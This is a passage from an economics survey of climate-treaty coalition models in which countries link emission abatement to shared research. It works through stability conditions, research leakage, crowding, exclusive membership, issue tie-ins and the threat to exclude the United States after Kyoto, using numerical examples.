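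In this model, standards alone do not attract members. Without shared research, the coalition is small and its members behave much like outsiders, so a standard affects both groups similarly. When research is shared, the coalition is larger and its members already abate a good deal, so the standard mainly burdens outsiders and makes staying outside less attractive.

The combination also did better on welfare. A strict enough standard alone could cut emissions as much as full cooperation would, or more, but it never achieved the same welfare because it cut them inefficiently. A standard combined with shared research could achieve the same welfare as full cooperation. Lessmann and Edenhofer suggest that countries might negotiate the standard separately, before the treaty, which would help participation in the treaty without complicating it.

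Their finding that standards alone do not attract members may be specific to their model. In the original ten-country example, a rule that every country must abate at least five units raises the stable coalition from three members to six, with no research involved. But these six abate only one unit more than the rule requires, so membership adds little abatement. If the countries also share research with γr = 2, the same rule raises the coalition from seven members to nine. In both models the result depends on outsiders obeying the standard, and neither model explains why they would.

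### Models in which outsiders receive some of the research

In several models, part of the research reaches outsiders, and the resulting coalitions range from pairs of regions to full participation. The most recent, in *Environmental Agreements, Research and Technological Spillovers* (Eichner and Kollenbach, 2022), covers the world's 30 largest emitters and producers of renewable energy, which account for more than 85 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions.

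| Model | What members share or decide jointly | What reaches outsiders | Largest stable coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagashima and Dellink | Knowledge that lowers abatement costs | Varies between scenarios | Mostly pairs; sharing added one group of three |
| El-Sayed and Rubio, joint spending | Research results and spending | A fixed share of the research, and lower emissions | Six, falling to three as leakage grows |
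| El-Sayed and Rubio, sharing only | Research results | A fixed share of the research, and lower emissions | All countries |
| Rubio | Results and spending on zero-emission energy | A fixed share of the research, and lower emissions | All countries if climate damage is high enough; six of ten in a low-damage example |
| Eichner and Kollenbach, complete contract | Emissions, research and renewable capacity | A tenth of the research, and lower emissions | Three to five of 30 |
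| Eichner and Kollenbach, without capacity | Emissions and research | A tenth of the research, and lower emissions | Up to all 30 |

Leakage explains only part of these differences, and what a country saves and loses by leaving matters more. El-Sayed and Rubio's two agreements have the same leakage, as do Eichner and Kollenbach's two contracts, yet within each pair the coalitions differ greatly in size.

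In Nagashima and Dellink's simulations, a country loses little by leaving because the moderate spillover helps only with abatement, which is the weaker kind of inducement. As El-Sayed and Rubio point out, the size of the spillover also depends on a level of technology that the model takes as given, so membership does not lead any region to do more research. A 2011 follow-up by Nagashima and colleagues let technology respond to policy but left out knowledge spillovers. According to El-Sayed and Rubio, its results were also pessimistic, with smaller stable coalitions where the gains from cooperation were larger.

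#### Joint spending against sharing alone

In El-Sayed and Rubio's joint-spending agreement, where research serves abatement, leakage limits the size of the coalition. (Their paper uses γ for the share that leaks, the reverse of its meaning here.) With ten countries, six members stay only if at least 95 per cent of the research stays inside the coalition. Five stay if at least 76 per cent does, and four if at least 52 per cent does. With more leakage than that, the coalition has three members, the same as in the standard abatement game.

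A numerical example with 2.5 per cent leakage helps explain why even near-perfect secrecy does not hold a larger coalition together. Each member of a full coalition invests 2 units in research. A country that left would invest 0.024, almost 99 per cent less. Global emissions would rise by more than 8 per cent, but the country would bear only its own share of the resulting damage, which is less than it would save by cutting its research.

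If members only have to share results, each of the ten invests 0.2 units. A country that leaves still cuts its research by 88 per cent, but it saves much less, because the cost of research rises with the square of the amount and a member's research bill is only a hundredth of what it would be under joint spending. The saving no longer makes up for the loss of shared research and the extra climate damage, so every member stays.

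El-Sayed and Rubio calculate that the sharing agreement brings less than 19 per cent of the cost reduction available from full cooperation when there are ten countries, and less than 2 per cent when there are a hundred. The number of members is a poor guide to what an agreement accomplishes. By their figures for the example with 2.5 per cent leakage, six countries that spend jointly reduce the world's total costs by almost as much as ten countries that only share, and they reduce emissions slightly more.

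#### Research that can eliminate emissions

Rubio's agreement also requires joint spending, and in his low-damage example a stable coalition is again limited to six countries. But in his model, enough research produces a breakthrough technology that supplies energy without emissions. If climate damage is high enough to justify developing it, all countries can form a stable coalition.

In an example with ten countries and 5 per cent leakage, three members are enough to develop the clean technology when damage is moderate. Further members spread the cost of the research without making the technology any cleaner, so each member pays less as the coalition grows. In the full coalition, each country invests 0.1 units and emissions are zero. A country that left would invest 0.077 but go back to polluting energy. Its net benefit would fall from 49.90 to 49.01 because it would suffer climate damage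 from its own emissions and produce slightly less energy.

When each unit of emissions does more than twice as much damage, a country that leaves would not save on research either, because it would receive only a small part of the members' results and would choose to invest 0.179 units on its own. The gains from full cooperation are also larger in this case. They are 23 and 59 per cent of net benefit in the two examples where all ten countries join, compared with about 0.2 per cent in the low-damage example, where only six do. This reverses the paradox of cooperation, in which participation falls as the potential gains rise.

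The ten-country example behaves the same way if emissions can reach zero. In the variant with cheaper abatement at ρ = 2, the coalition stops at five. If each country has only ten units of emissions to eliminate, however, each member of a full coalition can do so at a cost of 2.6 and receives 97.4. If one country left, the other nine would still eliminate their emissions, but the leaver, without the shared technology, would abate only one unit and receive 90.5. No country gains by leaving, so the coalition of all ten is stable. At such a low cost, each member would eliminate its emissions out of self-interest, so membership no longer requires a sacrifice.

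Rubio's proof that the full coalition can be stable covers leakage of up to about 68 per cent with ten countries. He expects the result to hold at higher rates, provided that some of the research stays inside the coalition. More leakage also lowers the level of climate damage at which the full coalition becomes stable. This is probably because the research of a country that leaves reduces emissions in other countries when it leaks, so the country has more reason to invest and saves less by leaving.

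Other studies disagree about whether breakthrough technologies improve climate treaties. Barrett argued in 2006 that they generally would not, except for those with increasing returns to scale. Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009), in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?*, reached a more favourable conclusion by focusing on the research phase. El-Sayed and Rubio attribute the difference partly to an assumption that more research makes the technology cheaper to adopt.

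#### When leaving disrupts the treaty

In Eichner and Kollenbach's model, research either lowers the cost of building renewable capacity, such as wind and solar farms, or protects a country from climate damage. Both benefits add to the country's own payoff without changing its emissions, so this research works like productivity research. An outsider receives 10 per cent of every other country's research, and coalition members receive between 15 and 100 per cent of one another's.

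If members decide jointly on emissions, research and renewable capacity, only three to five of the 30 countries join. If members receive no more of the research than outsiders do, at most three join. Eichner and Kollenbach's formula shows that any number of countries would all join if outsiders received less than half of the spillover that members receive and the research were valuable enough. In their calibration, the research is not nearly valuable enough. Their index of climate costs relative to research benefits is above 1.17, and it would have to fall below 0.4 even if members shared everything.

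Much larger coalitions are possible if the treaty covers emissions and research but lets each government decide on its own renewable capacity. Near the end of such a treaty, governments build less capacity because they cannot be sure that a new agreement will make the investment worthwhile. Economists call this a hold-up problem. If a country leaves, the remaining members prefer a short agreement, so investment drops at once and emissions rise. This prospect discourages countries from leaving, so the coalition can include as many as all 30 countries.

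A treaty on emissions alone, with no additional sharing of research, can also keep all 30 countries in through the same hold-up problem, so research is not the main source of this stability. Adding joint research allows large coalitions to last under a wider range of conditions, provided that members receive more than about a fifth of one another's research. With less sharing, joint research can make the coalition smaller, because members pay for additional research and get little in return. A treaty on emissions and renewable capacity has neither the hold-up problem nor shared research, and attracts at most three countries.

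Whether the larger coalitions would form depends on how strongly countries resist using less energy. Eichner and Kollenbach had no empirical estimate of that resistance or of how much research members would share with one another, so their calibration shows that a coalition of 30 is possible, but not that it is likely.

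## Whether each new member makes the club more or less valuable

In the ten-country example so far, the tenth member's research is worth as much to its partners as the second member's. Carraro and Marchiori assume instead that a member's gain from shared research rises with the size of the club up to a point and then falls. Once it starts to fall, fewer countries want to join, and the members may want to keep some countries out.

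### Why the gain can rise and then fall

Competition between firms is enough to produce this pattern. In the earlier made-up market of ten firms that each sell 11 units, we now assume that each partner's research lowers a member's cost per unit by 1.1, while outsiders' costs stay the same.

| Members | Fall in a member's unit cost | Sales per member | Sales per outsider | Profit per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
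| 2 | 1.1 | 11.9 | 10.8 | 141.6 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 171.6 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 13.5 | 8 | 182.3 |
| 8 | 7.7 | 13.1 | 5.4 | 171.6 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 11.9 | – | 141.6 |

Costs fall nine times as far in a club of ten as in a club of two, yet each member earns the same profit, because every rival in the larger club has the same low costs and the price has dropped by 9. Buyers receive most of the benefit, so a government that counted its consumers' gains as well as its firms' profits would prefer a larger club than these figures suggest.

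Carraro and Siniscalco also mention diminishing returns to research cooperation, which do not depend on rivalry. Silva and Yamaguchi (2021), in *Overlapping Climate Clubs*, model these diminishing returns for joint research on carbon capture and storage. A country with more partners has less time for each. It also loses efficiency with every partner it adds, because researchers in different countries trust one another less and work across distance, time zones and different habits. If every country makes the same effort and each partner adds 0.05 to the efficiency loss, their formula gives the highest output per country in a group of four, 52 per cent above what a country would produce alone. In a group of ten, output per country is 31 per cent above that level.

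### Crowding in the ten-country example

Crowding can be added to the example with one more term. A member's research gain becomes

P_t(k) = r(k − 1) − h(k − 1)²

where *h* measures how quickly additional partners get in one another's way. Outsiders still receive nothing, so γ = 1. The gain from free-riding on abatement is (k − 1)(k − 3)/2, as before, and a member stays if

r − h(k − 1) ≥ (k − 3)/2

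k ≤ (3 + 2r + 2h)/(1 + 2h)

With r = 5, all ten countries join if there is no crowding, but the stable coalition has only seven members if h = 0.5. Keeping all ten would then require an r of 8, compared with 3.5 without crowding.

The other three countries are free to join. An eighth member would raise the payoff of the existing seven from 39.5 to 44.5, because its extra abatement is worth more to them than the research they lose through crowding. The eighth country stays out because it already gets 51.5 as an outsider.

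*h* could also be negative, if research became more productive as the group grew. At *h* = −0.5, the research gain grows with the square of the club's size, just as the gain from free-riding does. The condition for staying then holds for any coalition and any positive *r*, so every country would join, however many there were.

### Open and exclusive membership

Carraro and Marchiori assume open membership, which lets any country join. Under exclusive membership, existing members can refuse an applicant. The distinction doesn't matter as long as members gain from every newcomer, but with stronger crowding they may not always gain. The table shows the example with r = 12 and h = 2.

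| Members (k) | Research gain per member | Inside payoff | Outside payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 27.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 32 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 33.5 | 29.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 32 | 39.5 |
| 7 | 0 | 27.5 | 51.5 |

Members do best in a coalition of five, where each gets 33.5. A sixth country would gain by joining, because its payoff would rise from 29.5 to 32, but its entry would lower the payoff of each of the other five from 33.5 to 32. A seventh country would not want to join, because its payoff would fall from 39.5 to 27.5. The coalition therefore has six members if membership is open and five if it is exclusive.

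Carraro and Siniscalco describe the same situation with three groups of countries: those that cooperate, those that would like to cooperate but are kept out, and those that prefer to stay out and free-ride. In the example, these groups have five, one and four countries. The countries are identical, so any of the five outsiders could be the one kept out. Each outsider would accept the sixth place if offered it, but would rather another country took it, because an outsider gets 39.5 once there are six members.

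If the research agreement stood alone, its members would want only four countries in it. Linking it to abatement makes them willing to accept a fifth, because another member now brings extra abatement as well as crowding. In the example, members never want to exclude anyone if h is 0.5 or less. Crowding can therefore limit how many countries join even when it is far too weak to make members want to refuse applicants.

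Excluding a sixth country benefits the five members but leaves the other countries worse off. With five members instead of six, total abatement is 30 instead of 40, and the ten countries' combined payoff is 315 instead of 350. The sixth country cannot compensate the members for admitting it, because it would gain 2.5 by joining while they would lose 7.5 between them. The other four outsiders would gain 40 in total from its admission, more than enough to compensate the members. But each would prefer to let the others pay, which is the same free-riding problem the club was meant to solve.

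The same conflict arises between firms. *Endogenous Formation of Joint Ventures with Efficiency Gains* (Yi 1998) models identical firms whose joint ventures become more efficient as they grow. A venture that included the whole industry was best for society, and it was stable if any firm could join. It was typically unstable if members could restrict entry, because they wanted to keep their rivals' costs high. Likewise, in the made-up market above, an outside firm always gains by joining, but members earn most in a club of six. States that regard AI as a source of strategic advantage might have a similar reason to keep a club small.

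However, exclusive membership is sometimes better than an open-door rule. In his paper on research coalitions, Yi found that when much of the knowledge leaks out, exclusive membership produces a more concentrated set of coalitions and more research across the industry. The case for open membership is therefore strongest when the benefits stay inside the coalition and members restrict entry to protect their advantage over outsiders.

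### When the two payoffs do not add up

All the calculations for r assume additivity, which means that a country's payoff from the linked agreement is the sum of what it would get from the two agreements separately. The stability condition can therefore compare a research advantage with a free-riding gain, each calculated on its own. Additivity fails whenever one agreement changes the other's costs or benefits.

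Research that makes abatement cheaper is an obvious non-additive case, and in the earlier variant of the example it limited the coalition to at most five members. Carraro and Siniscalco's own model of firms isn't additive either, because the shared research changes how much firms produce and how hard an emission target is to meet.

The policies themselves can also overlap, as Conconi and Perroni (2002) note of their model of trade and pollution in *Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations*. Firms in that model can cut emissions only by producing less, so a tax on emissions is also a tax on output and has some of the same effects as a tariff. A country that gives up tariffs under a trade agreement may then want a different emission tax, whatever the environmental agreement would otherwise require.

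*Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions* (Conconi, 2001) reviews two further results. Copeland (1990) showed that countries that agree to lower tariffs have an incentive to shift to trade barriers the agreement does not cover. Spagnolo (1996) found that threatening to end cooperation on two issues at once can work well when the issues are substitutes for a government, but can be counterproductive when they are complements. Losing two substitutes together hurts more than the sum of losing each alone, because each would have made up for the loss of the other. With complements, losing one already removes part of the other's value.

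These effects can change the size of the stable coalition considerably. At r = 2, with no crowding, the stable coalition in the example has seven members. If combining the agreements lowers each member's payoff by 3, the largest stable coalition has five members. If it raises each member's payoff by 3.5, eight countries join. The extra effort of negotiating two issues together would lower members' payoffs in this way if countries that stay out avoid it.

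Carraro and Marchiori use additivity to work out when countries would choose linkage in a vote held before negotiations begin. They require unanimity and assume that a government votes in favour only if its worst payoff with linkage is better than its best payoff without it. When research is excludable and members of the linked coalition are worse off than outsiders, a member must gain more on abatement by belonging to the larger coalition, rather than free-riding on the smaller one, than it loses by having fewer research partners. In the example without crowding, countries would reject linkage at r = 1, where a member gets 21.5 with linkage and could get 24.5 under separate agreements, but accept it at r = 2, where the figures are 39.5 and 33.5.

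### How large the environmental stakes are relative to the inducement

Conconi and Perroni show that offering two agreements only as a package can sometimes make full cooperation harder to sustain, although the example suggests otherwise. They call this package rule a "tie-in" and use "linkage" for the freedom to bargain over several issues at once. Whether the rule helps depends largely on how much is at stake in each agreement.

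Their model has three identical countries that trade with one another and suffer from one another's pollution. A package rule requires any group that cooperates on one issue to cooperate on the other. Without it, two countries can cooperate on trade and a different pair on the environment. Full cooperation is stable if no country or group can propose an alternative that benefits it and survives the others' response. In the ten-country example's coalition game, by contrast, a country that leaves expects the others to carry on as before.

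The table gives the payoffs for two of the numerical cases. In one case, imports make up a large share of demand for traded goods. In the other, that share is small and damage rises more steeply with emissions.

| Outcome | Many imports: leaver | Many imports: each of the others | Few imports: leaver | Few imports: each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three cooperate on both issues | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
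| One leaves the environmental agreement only | 0.742 | 0.697 | 0.936 | 0.867 |
| One leaves both, and the others continue both | 0.642 | 0.695 | 0.923 | 0.866 |
| One leaves both, and the others continue only trade | 0.607 | 0.692 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| No cooperation | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.863 | 0.863 |

With many imports, the package rule works as its supporters hope. Without the rule, a country can leave the environmental agreement, stay in the trade agreement and raise its payoff from 0.722 to 0.742. The other two countries cannot do better by retaliating. With the rule, the country has to leave both agreements and gets only 0.642, so it stays in both.

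With few imports, the rule has the opposite effect. A country that leaves both agreements gets 0.923, up from 0.907, because it loses little trade and still benefits from the other two countries' environmental cooperation. Without the rule, the other two would respond by ending that cooperation but continuing to cooperate on trade, which gives them 0.868 instead of 0.866. The leaver would then get 0.859, so it would not leave. Under the rule, the two can drop the environmental agreement only if they also drop the trade agreement, which would give them 0.863. They therefore keep both, and the country gains by leaving.

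Conconi and Perroni conclude that a package is more likely to help with environmental problems that are small compared with the gains from trade, and more likely to hinder cooperation on a problem as large as climate change. The evidence for harm is fairly weak, though. They tried 190 combinations of import share and damage. The package affected the stability of full cooperation in 37 per cent of them, and reduced it in only a tenth of those cases. The results also depend on how countries divide the gains, and under one standard bargaining rule the package makes no difference in either of the two cases in the table.

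Their more general point about relative stakes agrees with the ten-country example, where an ambitious treaty needed very valuable research to keep its members. The harmful case requires an environmental agreement that the remaining countries would abandon if they could do so without giving up anything else. It cannot arise in the ten-country example, because any two or more countries left in the coalition always prefer to keep abating together.

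Conconi also considers a rule of separation, which forbids countries from using sanctions on one issue to enforce cooperation on another. Such a rule can weaken cooperation by limiting punishment. But it can also help if it makes partial cooperation harder to sustain, because a country that withdraws then has less to free-ride on.

### Countries that belong to several clubs

Carraro and Siniscalco report that several coalitions usually form if countries that refuse an agreement can sign a different one among themselves. For identical countries whose abatement choices do not depend on one another's, one possible outcome is a set of three-country coalitions with one or two countries left over. In the ten-country example without research, replacing a single small treaty with three treaties of three countries each would raise total abatement from 16 to 28 and the combined payoff from 143 to 239.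 Both totals would still be less than half of what full cooperation would bring.

Research partnerships can also overlap. Silva and Yamaguchi note that China and the European Union each take part in several agreements on carbon capture. In their model, two countries share research if both agree, and a country may have as many partners as it likes. Three countries can therefore all work together, form a single pair, or form a hub and spokes, in which one country works with each of the other two but those two don't work together.

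The outcome depends on how much efficiency a country loses with each partner. In the central case, all three countries work together as long as a country with two partners loses less than about 19 per cent of its output. If the loss is slightly higher, the hub-and-spoke arrangement is stable, and if it is higher still, only a pair is stable. Each country works alone once having a single partner means losing more than about 31 per cent of its output.

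A hub does better than its spokes because it spends less on its own research. Over part of the range in which all three countries work together, one of them would rather be a hub, but it cannot stop the other two from becoming partners. Countries are harder to exclude when they can make agreements directly with one another than when they must all apply to a single club.

If the loss of efficiency from each partner is small enough, all countries can remain connected, and Silva and Yamaguchi's calculations extend this result to 197 countries. The result no longer holds if club members pay one another to equalize their payoffs. Each member then does more research for its partners' benefit, which makes staying out and enjoying the lower emissions more attractive. With payments and no loss of efficiency, a world of 196 to 198 countries has a single stable club of 70. The contrast resembles the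 one between El-Sayed and Rubio's two research agreements.

These large networks are not evidence that linkage works. The shared research reduces emissions directly, and its users make no separate promise to cut them, so a country gives up little by taking part. The model also assumes that outsiders get none of the research. Silva and Yamaguchi acknowledge in an earlier version, *Overlapping Climate Clubs under Transaction Costs* (2018), that leakage to outsiders would weaken the incentive to join.

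Overlapping partnerships threaten a linked agreement because they give countries another way to obtain the research. If a country that left the ten-country coalition at r = 2 could keep a private research deal with one former partner, the stable coalition would have six members instead of seven. With two such deals, it would have five. If the country could keep deals with all its former partners, the coalition would shrink to the three members it would have had without any shared research.

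## Unequal countries and the threat to exclude

The ten countries in the example all gain the same amount, *r*, from one another's research. Real countries can learn little from their partners and teach them a great deal, or the reverse. If the others excluded a country, its loss would depend on how much it learns from them, and theirs on how much it teaches them.

### A technological leader among ten countries

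Suppose nine of the ten countries gain 5 from each partner's research, while the tenth, a technological leader, gains only 1. No research leaks to outsiders, and abatement works as before. If the leader leaves the full coalition, it loses research worth 9 but gains 31.5 by free-riding on abatement, so it leaves. Any other country would lose research worth 45, so it stays. The nine form a stable coalition without the leader.

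A model that treated the ten countries as identical would miss this result. The research advantage of full membership averages 41.4 per country, well above the 31.5 needed, so a model that gave every country this average would predict that all of them join.

| Outcome | Leader's payoff | Payoff of each other country |
|---|---|---|
| The leader joins | 59 | 95 |
| The leader refuses, and the others exclude it | 81.5 | 81.5 |
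| The leader refuses, and the others still share research with it | 90.5 | 86.5 |

If the leader is excluded, it loses 9 and the other nine countries lose 45 in total. In the table, the leader's research is assumed to be worth no more to its partners than any other country's. If it were worth 10 to each of them, they would lose 90 in total.

The other nine could pay the leader to join. To match its payoff as an excluded outsider, the leader needs another 22.5, or 2.5 from each of them. They would then get 92.5 each, still more than the 81.5 that any of them would get by leaving. Identical countries could not finance such payments without first committing to stay, but these nine can, because they value the research enough to prefer membership even after paying. The payments work only if each of the nine expects to lose the research by leaving, since a country that could leave and keep it would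 get 126.5.

Tol, Lise and van der Zwaan (2000), in *Technology Diffusion and the Stability of Climate Coalitions*, doubt that payments can solve the climate problem. Poor countries are more vulnerable to climate change than rich ones, so they have more reason to want emissions cut and would have to pay the rich countries to do it. Payments from technological followers to a leader would often also go from poor to rich.

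Differences in how much countries care about the environment do not seem to help either. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) studied two types of countries that differ in their sensitivity to global pollution, and left research out of the analysis. They found that this difference does not enlarge the stable coalition and that any stable coalitions are very small.

With unequal countries, the outcome also depends on how members divide the gains and how outsiders react. Botteon and Carraro (1998), in *Environmental Coalitions with Heterogeneous Countries*, modelled five world regions with carbon leakage, which means that emissions rise elsewhere when members cut theirs. Leakage offsets part of the members' effort, which makes the coalition smaller and an agreement less likely. But it also makes large coalitions more profitable, so it can stabilize an agreement that many countries sign.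 Botteon and Carraro conclude that the amount of leakage and the rule for sharing the burden both determine which coalitions form. (The ten-country example has no such leakage.)

Unequal countries may also disagree about which partners they want. Carraro and Siniscalco describe a country that prefers two partners who would rather sign with someone else. They ask whether linking several issues could then lead to no stable agreement, or only a small one.

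### The offer of shared research to the United States

In March 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States was withdrawing from the Kyoto Protocol. The country had produced about 32 per cent of the industrialized countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Buchner and colleagues asked whether the European Union, Japan and the former Soviet Union could bring it back by offering to share research. They tested linkage among unequal countries and checked whether the partners would carry out the threat to exclude it.

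#### The model and the offer

They used ETC-RICE, which adds technical change to a climate-economy model by William Nordhaus and Zili Yang. It divides the world into six regions: the United States, the European Union, Japan, the former Soviet Union, China and the rest of the world. Each region plans its investment, research spending and abatement over time. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises output and lowers emissions per unit of output, so the model combines productivity research with abatement research.

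Some knowledge reaches every region, including those that don't cooperate. Members of a research coalition receive an additional share, β, of the world's knowledge. A higher β makes the members-only research more valuable, so β is more like the product γr in the ten-country example than γ alone. Buchner and colleagues tried six values of β between 0.10 and 1.50.

The European Union, Japan and the former Soviet Union meet their Kyoto targets in every scenario and keep to them indefinitely after 2010. China and the rest of the world never join. If the United States accepts the offer, it meets its Kyoto target and all four partners share research. If it refuses either part of the offer, it loses the members-only research but still benefits from the others' abatement and from the knowledge that reaches everyone.

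Buchner and colleagues deliberately chose conditions that favour linkage. They ruled out international trading in emission permits because it makes the targets cheaper to meet and so reduces the demand for research. Without trading, the three partners have as much as possible to offer.

#### Whether the United States would accept and stay

At every value of β, the United States would rather share research without meeting its target than do both, so there is a reason to make the research conditional on abatement.

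Once β reaches 0.66, all four partners do better under the full package than under Kyoto without the United States or shared research. All except the United States gain at every value tested. The United States is harder to satisfy because it must start paying for abatement and its own large research programme supplies much of what the others receive. Buchner and colleagues tested no value between 0.33 and 0.66, so the true threshold may be lower. Linear interpolation between the two results puts it a little below 0.6. At β = 0.66, the American gain is less than 0.1 per cent of the country's discounted consumption up to 2050.

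Once the package is in place, the United States would stay if β is at least 0.20 and the others would exclude it for leaving. None of the other three would gain by leaving the research agreement at any value of β tested.

The table shows payoffs as total discounted consumption up to 2050. If the United States stays out of Kyoto and there is no shared research, its payoff is 22.5259.

| β | United States accepts the package | United States refuses and loses the research | European Union excludes the United States | European Union shares research with it anyway |
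|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 22.4161 | 22.5172 | 27.6532 | 27.9043 |
| 0.20 | 22.4425 | 22.3200 | 27.9117 | 27.9185 |
| 0.33 | 22.4741 | 22.4452 | 27.8183 | 27.9367 |
| 0.66 | 22.5429 | 22.3643 | 27.9313 | 27.9758 |
| 1.00 | 22.6031 | 22.4379 | 27.9804 | 28.0095 |
| 1.50 | 22.6777 | 22.5235 | 27.9072 | 28.0506 |

#### Whether the others would exclude it

The last two columns show whether the threat of exclusion is credible, meaning that members would still want to shut out a country after it refused to sign. Over the period to 2050, if the United States does not abate, the European Union is better off continuing to share research with it at every value of β. Japan prefers exclusion only at β = 0.20, and the former Soviet Union only at 0.33. Over the shorter period to 2010, all three prefer exclusion at 0.20 and 0.66, and none does at the other four values. The offer therefore passes every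 test only at β = 0.66 over the shorter period.

The three partners value the research far more than American abatement. At β = 0.66, the European Union's payoff rises by 0.120 when the four share research without any American abatement, and by only another 0.010 if the United States also meets its target. If it expects the others to go on sharing, the United States will refuse, because research without abatement gives it 22.6366 instead of the 22.5429 it would get from the full package. (With frontier AI, the United States would more probably be the country that excludes others.)

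#### How reliable the thresholds are

The payoffs after exclusion move irregularly with β. Up to 2010, Japan's payoff falls from 6.4380 at β = 0.20 to 6.1892 at 0.33, then rises to 6.4358 at 0.66. A higher β gives the three remaining partners more knowledge to share, so the drop has no obvious economic explanation, and Buchner and colleagues offer none. When all four share research, the payoffs rise smoothly with β. The irregular values may come from the numerical method used to solve the model.

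This matters most for the threshold of 0.20, which depends on a sharp fall in the United States' payoff from exclusion between the first two values of β. If that payoff had stayed near 22.517, the United States would also have refused at 0.20 and 0.33. The conclusion is safer from 0.66 upwards, because the United States' payoff from accepting the package is higher than any of its six payoffs from exclusion.

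The test of credibility also contains a discrepancy. Two tables in the paper list the partners' payoffs from sharing research with a non-abating United States, and they differ on two values for the period to 2050. Japan's payoff at β = 0.66 is 12.1761 in one table and 12.1891 in the other, and the former Soviet Union's at β = 1.50 is 3.8884 in one and 3.8894 in the other. In each case, exclusion is better for the region if the lower figure is correct and worse if the higher one is. The European Union's preference is the same in both tables, so the three regions would still not agree on exclusion.

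### Sharing research without abatement targets

Because the partners were so keen to share research, Buchner and colleagues also examined an agreement without emission targets. If β is at least 0.20, the four industrialized regions would all gain from such an agreement and none would leave it. An agreement among all six regions is stable over the same range.

Under the research-only agreement, global emissions are about 13 per cent higher in 2010 and 48 to 49 per cent higher in 2050 than if the European Union, Japan and the former Soviet Union meet their Kyoto targets and the United States does not. If all six regions share research, emissions are still about 2 per cent higher in 2010 and 10 per cent higher in 2050.

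The research-only agreement also drops the three regions' Kyoto targets, so these increases are not the effect of shared research alone. Buchner and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also attribute the increases to economic growth, which they say raises emissions more than cleaner technology lowers them. Their figures suggest that growth had a small role. When four regions share research, emissions per unit of output rise by almost the same percentage as total emissions, which implies that world output changes by less than 1 per cent. Separating the effect of shared research from that of dropping the targets would require a scenario with neither targets nor shared research.

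Later work partly supports the idea of a research-only treaty. Carraro and Buchner (2004), in *Economic and Environmental Effectiveness of a Technology-based Climate Protocol*, found that countries are more likely to keep an agreement on climate technology than one on emissions, but that a technology agreement may not reduce greenhouse gases enough without a commitment to cut emissions.

Other models suggest that research could do more to reduce emissions. Tol, Lise and colleagues, in *Technology Development and Diffusion and Incentives to Abate Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, agree that countries would rather cooperate on technology than on abatement. In their model, abatement becomes cheaper as countries do more of it. Better technology need not lead to more abatement, but for reasonable parameter values it does. Hoel and de Zeeuw (2013), in *Technology Agreements with Heterogeneous Countries*,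 point out that many countries might cut emissions substantially without any agreement to do so if abatement became cheap enough. But they find that if any group of countries becomes willing to pay more for emission cuts, the research coalition stays the same size or shrinks, and total emissions may rise or fall.

### Why members may not carry out the threat

The same problem arises among ten identical countries. The threat of exclusion can persuade a country to abate before it decides, but once it has refused, it abates one unit whether or not the others share research with it. Each of the others would then lose *r* and gain nothing by excluding it, so in a single round of the game the threat is not credible for any positive *r*.

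At r = 3.5, a credible threat to exclude keeps all ten countries in the linked coalition. If no country believes the threat, all ten still share research but only three cooperate on abatement. The combined payoff then falls from 815 to 458, and total abatement falls from 100 units to 16.

Tol and colleagues examined a threat to withhold technology that makes abatement cheaper. In their model, the technology improves as countries abate, and a coalition can restrict it to members. The restriction hurts a country that leaves, but it also hurts the coalition, because the country can withhold its own technology in response and may emit more once it loses access to the coalition's.

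Tol and colleagues also simulated one small country leaving a large coalition, and compared its loss from the restriction with its gain from free-riding. In the base case, the gain was about 1,000 times the loss. The most favourable combination of costs, climate damage, learning and discounting reduced this to about 30 times. Adding private benefits from abatement, such as cleaner local air, increased the loss, but even with benefits they considered unrealistically large, it was only 57 per cent of the gain. Part of the reason is that their technology only makes abatement cheaper, so a country that does not care about climate change has no use for it.

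The coalition loses less by excluding a small country than a large one, because a small country has less technology to withhold. The threat to exclude is therefore least credible against the countries that contribute most. In the ten-country example, members would lose nothing by excluding a country whose research was useless to them, but a technological leader could expect them not to carry out the threat.

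Exclusion becomes more credible if members would rather have fewer research partners. In the earlier version of the example with crowding, r = 5, h = 0.5 and the stable coalition has seven members. If one of them stopped abating, each of the other six would gain 12.5 from research if they excluded it and 12 if they didn't. Excluding it would therefore be in their interest, and none of them would want a private deal with it. Competition between firms can have the same effect. But crowding also reduces the stable coalition from ten countries to seven.

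### Treaty rules, reputation and repeated dealings

Tol and colleagues conclude that exclusion would have to be automatic. A treaty could state that only countries that meet their abatement obligations receive the shared research, so members would have no decision to make after a refusal. The package rule in Conconi and Perroni's model works this way, and countries cannot waive it when it becomes inconvenient, but real governments can amend or ignore a treaty. If every member loses by excluding a country, they all have reason to make an exception.

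Requiring unanimity for exceptions would make the threat to exclude more credible if at least one member gained from the exclusion. A member that competes with the excluded country or learns little from it could block an exception. If the countries were identical and there were no crowding, no member would want to block one.

Controlling the technology is also difficult. Tol and colleagues note that companies, not governments, hold most of the relevant patents, and that patent piracy is common. They think trade rules might allow a pool of climate technology reserved for cooperating countries.

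Strict conditions can also give a reluctant country more bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only if at least 55 countries ratified it, including industrialized countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States withdrew, the protocol could not meet the second condition without Russia. Buchner and colleagues report that Russia used this power to obtain concessions that weakened the agreement. An automatic exclusion clause might not have the same effect, because the remaining members could continue without the country that refused. But a clause that ended the whole agreement when one country left would give every member this power.

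Repeating the game can make exclusion worthwhile. Suppose the ten identical countries each have r = 4 and play every year. In the full coalition, each gets 86 a year. If one country refuses to abate, the annual payoffs are as follows.

| Response to the refusal | Each of the nine members | The country that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Members exclude it | 73.5 | 81.5 |
| Members go on sharing research with it | 77.5 | 117.5 |

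Excluding the country leaves each member 4 a year worse off than tolerating its refusal. If exclusion persuades the country to return, each member is from then on 8.5 a year better off than if it had tolerated the refusal. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, exclusion is worthwhile if the country returns within about 23 years.

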